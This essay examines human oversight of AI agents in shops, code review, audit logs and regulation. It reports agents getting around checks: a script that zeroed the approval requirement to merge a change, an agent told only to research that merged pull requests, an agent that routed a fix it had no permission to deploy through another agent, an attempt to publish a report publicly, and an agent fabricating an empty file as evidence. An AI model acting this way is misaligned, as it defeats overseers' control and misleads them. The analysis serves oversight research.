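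An unusual request could still get through every check. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until another employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. Claudius also tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, until somebody objected. In both cases a colleague caught the problem by reading the chat, though no procedure required anyone to do so. Wall Street Journal reporters also quickly manipulated the agent when they got a machine in their newsroom, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026).

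### Better models or better procedures?

Project Vend doesn't show which of its changes made the shop profitable, because several happened together. The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, both more capable than the model in the first. Anthropic's employees, who were the shop's customers, had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for discounts, a change that would have improved the shop's finances even with the old model and rules.

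A test that separated the effect of the new model from that of the new procedures would run four shops, one for each combination of old or new model and old or new procedures. Andon Labs already has a simulated vending business, Vending-Bench, where this would be inexpensive. A simulation would measure well whether the agent sells below cost, but it would be poor at producing unusual customer requests, such as a proposal to trade onions.

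Andon Labs' later businesses give some idea of what a newer model does with less support, though none is a controlled comparison. The company had Luna, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, open a shop in San Francisco with $100,000. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna wrote an attendance policy, then lost track of it while an employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had given warnings and arranged training, but it recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules. People at the company then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

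An agent named Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a café in Stockholm, along with canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu uses. An Andon Labs employee explained that Mona forgets old orders once they no longer fit into the text it can process at one time (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). The café took in $5,700 in roughly its first month and spent over $16,000, some of it on setup. It was still unprofitable in November, with fewer than ten purchases on most days (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*). With so few customers, the café might lose money even if its agent made no purchasing mistakes.

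Both agents had trouble with something that ordinary business procedures handle. A purchasing system that shows past orders before accepting a new one would probably have prevented the mistake with the gloves, whichever model placed the order. Luna's case shows that a written rule also needs something to trigger it. In Project Vend, every new request triggered the rule, but nothing made Luna open the attendance policy when someone was late. This suggests that procedures explain a good part of the improvement in the second phase, at least for errors that come from missing or forgotten information. Better models may well explain the rest, and a future model that reliably remembers its own orders would need fewer of these reminders.

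In *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson says he doubts that humans could do much better than the vending agent after its first year, but that the café and the shop are messier. Volume matters as well as complexity. When about 25 journalists at Fortune sent another of his agents dozens of requests at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't, an error that no one could have caught by checking its notes without the deliveries.

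Procedures can make irregular work easier to check when every case has something in common. Even an odd product has a purchase price and a sale price, so a shop can require its agent to look up both. Every waiting charge involves an appointment, an arrival and a departure, so the chain in the freight example could require its agent to attach all three times before agreeing to pay. An auditor could then at least see whether the truck had waited. But nobody would have thought to add a field for onion contracts, and no form can establish which of three companies broke the glasses. In such cases, a company still needs someone who knows the business and has enough time to read what the agent is doing.

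## Code review when agents write the code

Programming can be as irregular as running a shop, because nobody can list in advance the steps for tracking down an unfamiliar bug. But in most software teams, a finished change has to pass the same few checks no matter how its author arrived at it.

### From a proposed change to a merge

Suppose an online shop is charging some customers tax twice. A developer or an agent searches the code, tries three wrong explanations, and then finds two lines that both add the tax. Once a fix seems to work, its author opens a pull request, which is a proposal to change the team's shared code. The pull request shows every added and deleted line (the "diff") and describes what the change is for.

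Opening the pull request usually starts automated tests. One might place a $100 order through the checkout and check that the total is correct. A reviewer reads the diff and either approves it or asks for changes. Somebody then merges the change into the main version of the code, and customers may be using it minutes later. If the shop now charges no tax, the team can revert the change, which restores the old lines. Many teams do this on GitHub, a website for storing and reviewing code, which they can set to block a merge until the tests pass and a second person approves.

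The pull request gives a reviewer everything a fixed handoff can offer. Work pauses before the merge, the diff defines what to check, the tests and description supply criteria, a named reviewer is responsible, and GitHub keeps a record. Software teams also have two advantages over a hospital ward, since machines do part of the checking and the team can undo a bad merge. If people can't oversee agents even under these conditions, they are unlikely to manage it in hospital discharge. Success in code review, however, may be due to the tests and the option to revert rather than the handoff.

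### How 17 developers oversee their agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as do the researchers. The developers described four kinds of oversight. Before a task, they limited what the agent could do, for example with a list of things it must never delete. Many then drafted a plan with the agent and split the work into small pieces. While the agent worked, they could watch its log and stop it, but they rarely did. Afterwards they reviewed the result by reading the diff, running tests or asking another AI model to judge it.

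Only the later review happens at or near the pull request, but planning affects how easy that review is. One developer wanted each piece of work to have "minimal side effects" and to be testable on its own. These developers were in effect creating small fixed boundaries inside irregular work. The small tasks probably also explain why hardly anyone watched the agent live, so that finding may not hold for agents that work for hours.

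Because agents produced so much code, the developers took shortcuts in reviewing it. They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, skimmed summaries, and trusted the agent more when they knew less themselves. One developer shipped a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. Many took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One argued that if people could guarantee the tests, a team could treat the code as a "complete black box".

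That condition is hard to meet because tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, and an agent that writes both the code and the tests can put the same misunderstanding into both. If it mistakenly has the shop add tax before subtracting a discount, it will write a test for the wrong total, and the test will pass. The researchers regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. Interviews can't show how many defects got through this way, though the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues suggests that programmers often miss them.

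The developers also reviewed some kinds of code more carefully than others. One was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Another read and approved every line of code that became part of a larger system, because colleagues would make decisions based on that developer's knowledge of it. Careful review took a lot of work, since an agent asked to fix one problem might also change something elsewhere, and the developer then had to read everything again.

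### Who reviews agents' changes

Public projects on GitHub show what happens on a larger scale. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had opened in fairly popular projects. About 61% had no recorded review, and by their counts only 16% had a review by a person. But projects differ a lot in their habits. Where the same projects had changes from both agents and people, the counts give a different picture:

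| | Agent-written changes | Human-written changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any recorded review | 71% | 65% |
| Review by at least one person | 30% | 31% |
| Review by people only | 6% | 17% |
| Share of people's comments that instructed an agent | 26% | 2% |

Within these projects, people were about as likely to review an agent's change as a person's, but they did different things in those reviews. A quarter of their comments on agents' changes told an agent to do something, such as fix a formatting error. The remaining comments include remarks like "thanks", so they don't show how closely anyone read the code. A missing review doesn't show that nobody read the change, because a maintainer can read it and merge it without commenting.

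Review of agents' work may also have become more common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent changes without any human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the usual rate for human-written changes. This may mean that teams were extending an existing checkpoint to agents, but 40.1% of agents' changes had been examined only by the developer who set the agent to work, compared with 21.5% for human-written changes. Agents' changes get more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as an author checking their own work.

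In some projects, the approval rule applied more strictly to agents than to people. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares 1,059 agent-written and 953 human-written changes in five projects. Reviewers approved 35% of the agents' changes and 53% of the people's, and the projects merged about 95% of approved changes in both groups. Among changes that nobody else had approved, 61% of the human-written ones were merged, usually by their authors, but only 12% of the agent-written ones were. In one project, reviewers approved just 17 of 162 human-written changes, and the authors merged 136 of the other 145 themselves.

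So insiders in these projects had partly been skipping the handoff that agents went through. It became a stricter checkpoint for agents, most of which were versions of Devin. The lower approval rate could mean that reviewers found more errors in the agents' code or trusted it less. In another project, reviewers didn't approve an agent's fix, but the same deletion went through under a person's name, which looks more like distrust.

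### More code than people can read

The engineer Addy Osmani argues in *Agentic Code Review* (2026) that review used to keep pace because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. An agent can now write a thousand lines before a person has read a paragraph.

Repository studies fit this account, though not perfectly. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. But Agarwal and colleagues found that projects merged agents' changes several times faster and discussed them less. Both could be true if projects merge most agent changes with little discussion and the rest need a lot.

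Some changes go unmerged because nobody reviews them. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes research that classified rejected agent changes by hand and found that most had been abandoned by reviewers, were duplicates, or had failed builds or tests. Larger changes were less likely to be merged, whichever agent wrote them. A low acceptance rate is therefore poor evidence that reviewers are catching errors. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) could only modestly predict the number of comments and the time to merge from the change itself, and suggests that reviewer availability and team habits play a major role.

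Companies report large increases in the amount of code to review. *Scaling Code Reviews* (Appajodu and Boyapati) reports that at Salesforce, the amount of code rose by about 30%, pull requests regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 lines, and reviews took longer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. Anthropic (2026) also reports merging about 2,500 changes a day in May and over 30,000 a day in September. The September figure may be a peak, because *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) reports that the company's chart reached its highest point, 30,401, on 9 September. Spending five minutes on each of 30,000 changes in a day would take more than 300 full-time reviewers.

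### Companies that stop reviewing every change

Some companies have responded by no longer having a person review every code change. The web-hosting company Vercel used to require a person's approval for every change to its largest collection of code. Vercel's *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* reports that an agent now reviews and merges most of them, and that the average wait before a merge fell from 29 hours to 10.9 hours.

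Anthropic bases human review on risk, reserving it for regulated or truly critical code, according to Clinton in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. AI reviewers approve other changes, and people later examine a sample weighted towards the riskier ones. For much of its code, Anthropic has thus replaced a review checkpoint with an audit checkpoint.

In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026) write that the team tries to minimize human review time without increasing reverts or incidents. This aim is close to that of the cost-minimizing firm in Demirer and colleagues' model, with an added limit on visible failures.

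By that standard the team is doing well. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) reports that from June to September, the team's merged changes more than doubled while the share it had to revert fell by more than 40%. The number of reverts may still have risen, because doubling the changes and cutting the revert rate by 40% would mean 20% more reverts. A team also reverts only the mistakes it notices, and it may notice fewer if people read less of the code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete picture of the code in their head.

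paddo, a software blogger, objects that every AI reviewer in this process is a version of Claude. In paddo's own records, a different company's or version's model might be expected to add little after Claude had passed a change, but a second model found a serious bug in 29 of 51 such cases. One developer's records can't establish a general rate, though the result suggests that reviewers built on the same model share blind spots, as the two agents in Anthropic's shop did. Clinton's figures also leave room for other checks. By the company's estimate, its current automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website, which means it would have missed the other two thirds.

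Clinton also describes a human checkpoint that worked. An agent at Anthropic investigated technical failures but had no permission to deploy fixes. After a model upgrade, it asked another Claude agent over Slack to push a fix. No one had planned for this route, but the fix still had to go through a person, who stopped it.

Studies of what happens to code after the merge don't settle whether lighter review is safe. *Will It Survive?* (2026) cites research by Kraishan that followed changes for 90 days and found that no agent's code needed more follow-up edits than people's, although teams reverted Devin's changes more often. According to *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), other research found that people's changes kept all their added lines slightly more often than any agent's, and that people do about 83% of the later maintenance on AI-generated files. None of these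 studies counted defects directly, and code can survive unedited either because it is good or because nobody has looked at it since.

At Honeycomb, which sells tools for monitoring software, merges on the busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to 74. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that incidents grew roughly in proportion, so the risk per change stayed about the same but customers experienced more failures.

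### Approvals that a person may not have given

GitHub's record of an approval shows which account gave it. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines how little that can mean at Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji leads a team of three engineers. From 3 October 2026, GitHub blocked any merge into the company's main code that lacked passing tests or an approval from an account other than the author's. Excluding routine bot updates, all 263 merges up to 16 October met both conditions.

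For 71 of them, however, the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account. In 57 of those cases, the change also showed signs of having been written by an agent, though the record listed one person as its author and another as its approver. Manji had made some of the approval decisions personally and left others to the agents, but nobody recorded which, so an auditor could not tell from GitHub whether a person had decided to approve a given change.

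The agents could also switch the checkpoint off, because Manji's account had permission to change the rules. On 29 September, before the team consistently enforced the rules, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the requirement ten seconds later. A few weeks earlier, an agent explicitly told to do research and take no action had merged two pull requests. Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and counting only approvals from people.

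Manji also asked the two other engineers when their reviews had made a difference. Both said it was when they tested a change against something outside the diff, such as real data. One engineer found that a test that had passed in the official run failed in three of five runs on their own computer. The same engineer approved two changes on condition that somebody first fix a misleading figure. GitHub has no conditional approval, and the team merged both changes without the fix.

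### From approving steps to approving results

Coding agents also run commands as they write code, and Claude Code originally asked for permission before each one. Experienced users were more likely to turn these requests off, but Anthropic cautions that this may be partly because they were changing a default they never wanted, rather than because their trust had grown.

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for individual and team accounts. An AI classifier now examines each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97% of requests to run a command but rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed. This suggests that they pay more attention when asked about the task as a whole, though a rejected plan may only reflect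 a change of mind.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which it replaced the text of one harmless request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command in 13.6% of cases, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already answered 50 or more requests refused only about 5% of the time. Adding the testers' review to the classifier would have helped little, because they stopped just six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through.

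The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so developers at work might do better. Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run uninterrupted, and it doesn't report how many safe commands the classifier blocked in the experiment. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that having a human check every step provided little real oversight.

At Adobe and Nuro, agents now work this way and give engineers finished pull requests to review. The engineers check the result instead of each step, but their review covers only the code. During one task at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. The classifier blocked the attempt. If it hadn't, rejecting the agent's pull request later would not have made the report secret again.

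### Would agents have spread without the handoff?

Bashi AI offers some evidence that human handoffs weren't necessary for deployment. Before the team began working under the approval rule in late September, it merged 391 changes, many of them written by agents. Of these, 379 had passed tests, but only 127 had an approval from a second account. Vercel kept using agents after it dropped human approval for most changes. Neither case shows that this was safe, but both companies were willing to rely on agents without a person at the handoff.

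The boundary may still matter for automated checks. Tests need a defined version of the code to run on, and a team can revert a change easily only if it arrived as a unit. At Bashi AI, an agent once combined seven related pull requests in 58 seconds on a working copy where GitHub's rules didn't apply. For six of them, the tests on the final version began only after the merge. Those tests all passed, and the combined change later went through the normal checks, but having good tests had not ensured that anyone saw the results before the merge.

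*A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) finds that projects accept agents' changes to documentation and build settings more often than their new features and bug fixes. Ease of testing doesn't fully explain this pattern, because automated tests are much better at checking a bug fix than at judging whether an explanation is clear. All of these changes pass through the same kind of handoff, so it can't account for the difference either. Perhaps maintainers accept documentation more readily because a mistake in it does less damage.

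Reversibility has limits of its own. Reverting the online shop's code stops the double tax, but it doesn't refund anyone or restore deleted records. To separate the three explanations, researchers could compare cases that differ in one respect and are otherwise as similar as possible:

| Comparison | Result if human handoffs matter most | Result if testing matters most | Result if reversal matters most |
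| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good or poor tests, same approval rules | Little difference | Agents do more work where tests are good | Little difference |
| Approval required or optional, same tests | Agents do more work where approval is required | Little difference | Little difference |
| Ordinary code or database changes that delete data, same tests and approval rules | Little difference | Little difference | Agents do more of the ordinary code |

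These comparisons would explain where companies use agents, but measuring safety would require a separate experiment. A company like Vercel could randomly assign some low-risk changes to a human reviewer and others to an agent, plant known defects in both groups, and count how many are merged. If human reviewers add nothing once good tests and AI reviewers are in place, about the same number of defects should be merged in each group. The planted defects should include some that no test covers, such as a correctly calculated tax that the shop was never supposed to charge.

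## Audit records and official guidance for work without fixed steps

Someone who audits merged code has a diff for each change. An agent that reads messages, looks things up and instructs other agents may leave no such unit to examine, so its auditor depends entirely on what the software recorded. A reviewer can hold up the work until somebody supplies a missing fact, but a fact that nobody recorded may be gone by the time of an audit.

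### A payment to the wrong account

Suppose a furniture maker uses one agent to deal with suppliers and another to make payments. At 9:00 the first agent reads a fraudulent e-mail that appears to come from the timber supplier and gives a new bank account. The agent looks up the supplier in a database and finds the old account and an employee's note from March saying that the supplier plans to change banks. It then tells the payments agent that the new account is "confirmed". The payments agent updates the supplier's record at 9:03 and pays an €8,000 invoice to the new account at 9:04.

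A log of tool calls would list all five actions with their times, and the software allowed every one of them. The log still couldn't answer the questions an auditor would probably ask:

| Auditor's question | What the log shows | What it would also have to show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the company's rule on new bank details apply? | The agent updated a supplier record | That the field it changed was a bank account |
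| Where did the new account number come from? | The agent read an e-mail and a database entry | That the number came from the e-mail, which nobody had verified |
| Did the first agent have authority to order the change? | The software permitted each action | Who granted that authority, its limits, and whether it still applied at 9:03 |
| Could anyone have stopped the payment? | The payment left at 9:04 | Who had the power to stop it, and how long they had |

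The table follows Janssen's (2026) argument in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that a record can settle such questions only if it contains two things. One is a label that ties an event to the category a rule covers, such as a change of bank details. The other is the relation that the answer depends on, such as where a number came from or whether a permission was valid when the agent used it. In Janssen's example, one agent is allowed to read confidential documents about a deal and another is allowed to send messages to a trading desk. A list of these two permitted actions can't show whether secrets reached the traders, because that depends on whether the message drew on the documents.

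Janssen claims only that these two things are necessary. A record can contain both and still be false or incomplete. He plans to give three panels of experts the same cases with a bare log, a log that also traces where information came from, or a full record, but has not yet published results.

The third question in the table matters because an agent can get around its own limits by asking an agent with more access to act for it. Security specialists call the second agent a "confused deputy". Language models are prone to become confused deputies because developers generally don't train them to question the authority behind an instruction.

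*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a case in which agents lost track of where information came from. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a chat, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked a Claude agent to look up the list, Claude created an empty file with a suitable name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four of them spent four days searching for it while people told them it wasn't real. A log would have recorded the file's creation accurately, but it would have been useful only if it also recorded that the file had no source.

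Even a record of everything an agent read doesn't show what its action was based on. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes evidence that influences a decision from evidence that justifies it. The fraudulent e-mail was a good reason to phone the supplier, but it didn't justify changing the account number. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents respect this kind of limit across 450 tasks, by changing whether a statement's source was trusted while keeping its content and position the same. The agents acted differently in 5.4% of cases where the statement competed with other evidence, and in 1.7% where it supported that evidence. The source therefore made some difference, but untrusted statements could still affect what the agents did. An auditor who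 sees a correct action can't assume that the agent relied on evidence it was allowed to use.

### Why a complete log may not locate the decision

Even if the furniture maker's log contained all of this, it might still be unclear whether the decisive mistake was the first agent's trust in the e-mail or the second agent's payment. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) shows that two reasonable rules can give different answers even for a very simple system.

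His system has four steps, two of which have no effect. Of the other two, one retrieves a random value, 0 or 1, and the other acts on it, following the value 90% of the time and doing the opposite 10% of the time. The outcome depends equally on both. The first rule picks the last step at which a different action would still be expected to change the outcome. The second reruns each step in turn, keeping all later randomness the same, and picks the step that changes the outcome most. In 60 simulated runs, the first rule always picked the step that acted, while the second picked the retrieval step in 52.

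The two rules answer different questions, so neither is wrong. The first identifies the point where the outcome became inevitable, probably the payment in the furniture maker's case. The second identifies the step whose own action made the difference, probably the first agent's reading of the e-mail. A company needs the first rule to learn where it could last have intervened, and may need the second to learn what to repair. It should state in its audit report which question it is answering.

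The second rule also requires an unusual record, of the random draws in later steps, because language models choose their words partly at random and one step can't be rerun fairly without it. Even with that record, the retrieval appeared to have no effect in about one run in ten, because its direct effect and its effect through the later step cancelled out. Mahale planned to compare what monitoring tools highlight with what caused the outcome in a real system, but he had no access to one, so his result proves that the problem can occur but doesn't show how often it does.

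Sometimes no single step is decisive. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that harm can emerge from many actions that were each reasonable. It recommends deciding in advance who answers for the system, so that accountability doesn't depend on finding one culprit. This is sensible, but the person who answers for the payment still has to work out what to change.

### Checks that don't need an existing handoff

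*Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "human-on-the-loop" when AI acts first and staff review selected cases afterwards, as Utah plans for the last phase of its prescription pilot. The paper suggests judging this arrangement partly by whether staff find errors while they can still correct them. By that standard, an audit the next morning may be soon enough for a misfiled document but too late for a fraudulent payment. Companies that can't rely on an existing handoff have three main ways to choose what a person reviews.

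**Checks before costly or irreversible actions.** The furniture maker could require a person's approval before the first payment to any new account. This works whatever steps the agents took beforehand, because the check is attached to the payment itself. The prototype in *Agent-Native Applications* demonstrates some of the mechanisms for declaring such checkpoints in advance. Actions that reach outside the company are likely to need a check, since it usually can't take back a payment or a contract without the other side's cooperation.

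This approach fails mainly when actions that look harmless one at a time cause harm together. Reading the deal documents and writing to the trading desk would each pass as routine. The person approving the payment also needs to know that the account number came from an e-mail, or she may simply accept the word "confirmed". Checking every action doesn't solve the problem either. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that sending every action to a reviewer would satisfy the letter of the EU's oversight rule "while defeating its purpose".

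**Escalation on uncertainty.** Escalation suits irregular work because nobody has to predict where difficulties will arise. It fails mainly when the agent is confident but wrong. The furniture maker's first agent had an e-mail and a note that seemed to agree, so it might have reported high confidence. Testing a confidence threshold beforehand, as Chatrath and colleagues did, makes the number of such mistakes more predictable but doesn't eliminate them. Poursoltan and colleagues recommend tracking missed and delayed escalations, which requires someone to review cases the agent did not escalate.

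**Sampling finished cases.** A random sample can reveal mistakes that neither the agent nor its designers expected. If 1% of cases contain an error, the chance that a sample of n cases contains none is 0.99ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, that has to be at most 5%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The auditor therefore needs 299 cases, or roughly 300. The number changes a lot with the assumptions:

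| Situation | Cases needed for a 95% chance of seeing an error |
| --- | --- |
| 10% of cases are wrong | 29 |
| 1% are wrong | 299 |
| 1% are wrong, and the auditor notices half of the errors | 598 |
| 0.1% are wrong | 2,995 |

The main weakness of sampling, as with the insurance-approval agent's high-scoring answers, is that it leaves most errors uncorrected. Sampling is also harder in irregular work, which often comes in small, varied batches. A company with 500 cases a year, five of them wrong, would have to check 225 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If it had ten different kinds of case and wanted the same assurance about each, it would need ten separate samples. It could check far fewer cases if it knew where errors were likely. If all five errors were in the most unusual tenth of cases, 10% of those cases would be wrong, and a sample of 29 from that group would be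 enough. But somebody has to recognize which cases are unusual, and the fraudulent payment might have looked ordinary.

Auditors make mistakes too. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study in which AI and people extracted quality measures from hospital records. When the two disagreed, the person was wrong nearly half the time. A company that counted every disagreement as an AI error would overestimate the AI's error rate, possibly by a factor of two.

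The three approaches can partly make up for one another's gaps. The furniture maker could hold payments to new accounts, let its agents escalate other doubtful cases, and sample the rest to find what the first two checks miss.

### A framework for systems of several agents

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which Australia's Gradient Institute wrote for the country's industry department in August 2026, addresses cases where no single log records everything that happened. It distinguishes systems in which one organization governs every agent, systems in which several organizations share rules, and open environments such as the public internet. Its two most relevant proposals are readable summaries of handoffs between agents and tests of whether reviewers can reconstruct finished work, both intended for systems that one organization governs.

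For the furniture maker, a readable summary would show that the supplier agent had asked the payments agent to change an account, and why. In a reconstruction test, a reviewer would use the finished case to work out how the fraud succeeded. The framework's suggested measures include accuracy, how long reviewers take, which handoffs they miss and how confident they are. Confidence matters because a reviewer who wrongly believes she understands a case won't look further.

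To score the answers, the company has to know what really happened. The framework's related proposal for testing reviewers addresses this. Besides planting errors, a company can give people plenty of time to study past cases, then compare their findings with what reviewers catch under a normal workload.

The framework presents its controls as options that "could in principle" help, and it cites no trial of either the readable summaries or the reconstruction test. The nearest evidence comes from two other studies. Wu and colleagues' diagrams helped 20 people understand finished runs and find errors in them, and Anthropic planted dangerous commands to test whether people would notice them. Neither study used a workplace's own records of several agents working together.

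Some of the framework's other proposals are already in use. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires companies to log the full chain of an agent's actions. Some customer-facing systems use a structured format to pass work from one agent to another, though the structure is mainly meant to help the receiving agent. Widespread use of a control would show that it is practical, but not that it helps people find errors.

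Reconstruction gets harder when the agents belong to different organizations. If an outside company ran the payments agent, each company would hold only part of the log. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that workflows spanning several organizations have no shared mechanism for combining such evidence. The two companies could agree on a mechanism in their contract, but they would have to do so before anything went wrong.

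The framework suggests another reason why agents end up in standardized work. Conventional risk assessment requires a list of everything a system may do, and nobody can write one for an agent with a broad task. Many such agents therefore never get past the experimental stage, and companies usually win approval by narrowing the agent's job to something more procedural. This account is a snapshot based on conversations with people in industry, ten of whom are thanked by name, and not a survey. If it is right, agents would cluster in standardized work even if the checks there caught nothing, because that is the work risk assessors can approve.

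### What the EU and Singapore ask for

The EU's AI Act puts its logging and oversight duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness. An agent that only pays suppliers' invoices would normally fall outside them. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logging duty will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers regulated products.

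The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and monitor its operation. The article sets minimum log contents for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces at a distance, but not for other high-risk uses such as credit scoring. Logs for remote biometric identification must include when the system ran, which database it searched, the input that produced a match and who verified the result.

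Researchers disagree about how much the general rule implies. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that when people and AI work together, recording inputs, outputs and tool calls isn't enough to comply, and logs should also show changes of authority, oversight checkpoints and who made the final decision. Janssen thinks Article 12 itself requires less. He relies more on the separate oversight rule, arguing that people can't demonstrate effective oversight with a record that leaves the relevant question open. The wording of Article 12 supports Janssen's narrower reading, though a technical standard could add detail. A draft standard on logging was open for comment until 20 August, but Mahale found that the Commission, in requesting it, only told the drafters to cover everything in Article 12.

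Mahale also points out two gaps in the timetable. Since 2 August 2026, people affected by certain high-risk decisions have had a right to an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, but the duty to keep logs that might support such an explanation starts 16 months later. Once that duty applies, companies must keep technical documentation for ten years but need to keep logs for at least six months. An auditor who learns of a bad credit decision a year later may therefore find a good description of the system but no record of what it did that day.

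The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people be able to understand and monitor a high-risk system, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. It specifies a point of intervention in only one case. At least two competent people must separately confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. In all other cases, the company that provides the system must identify suitable oversight measures, which it can build in or leave for the deployer to put in place.

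Article 14 therefore doesn't require work to have fixed steps, but it depends on the provider foreseeing what oversight the work will need. A provider can plausibly do this for a credit-scoring tool. It is harder for a general-purpose agent that thousands of companies use in different ways, because the provider can't know where each company's work could pause. The right to "reverse" an output also helps only where reversal is possible.

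*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* explains that, elsewhere in the Act, a system that performs a "narrow procedural task" can fall outside the high-risk category if it doesn't materially influence a decision and doesn't profile people. Within the listed areas, the legal duty to provide oversight is therefore weakest for some of the most regular work, where a check may be easiest to place.

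On 22 January 2026, Singapore's digital ministry announced the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, guidance for organizations that deploy agents (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an update on 20 May covered multi-agent systems, agents from other companies, and people's tendency to trust automated output too readily.

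FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI* reports that organizations should choose suitable uses, limit an agent's autonomy and access beforehand, and define "significant checkpoints" that require human approval. This is more specific than Article 14, which doesn't generally require approval at any particular moment, but the deployer still has to decide which moments are significant. A company can do that without an existing handoff if it can predict which actions matter. If the furniture maker had required approval only for payments above €10,000, the fraudulent payment would not have needed approval.
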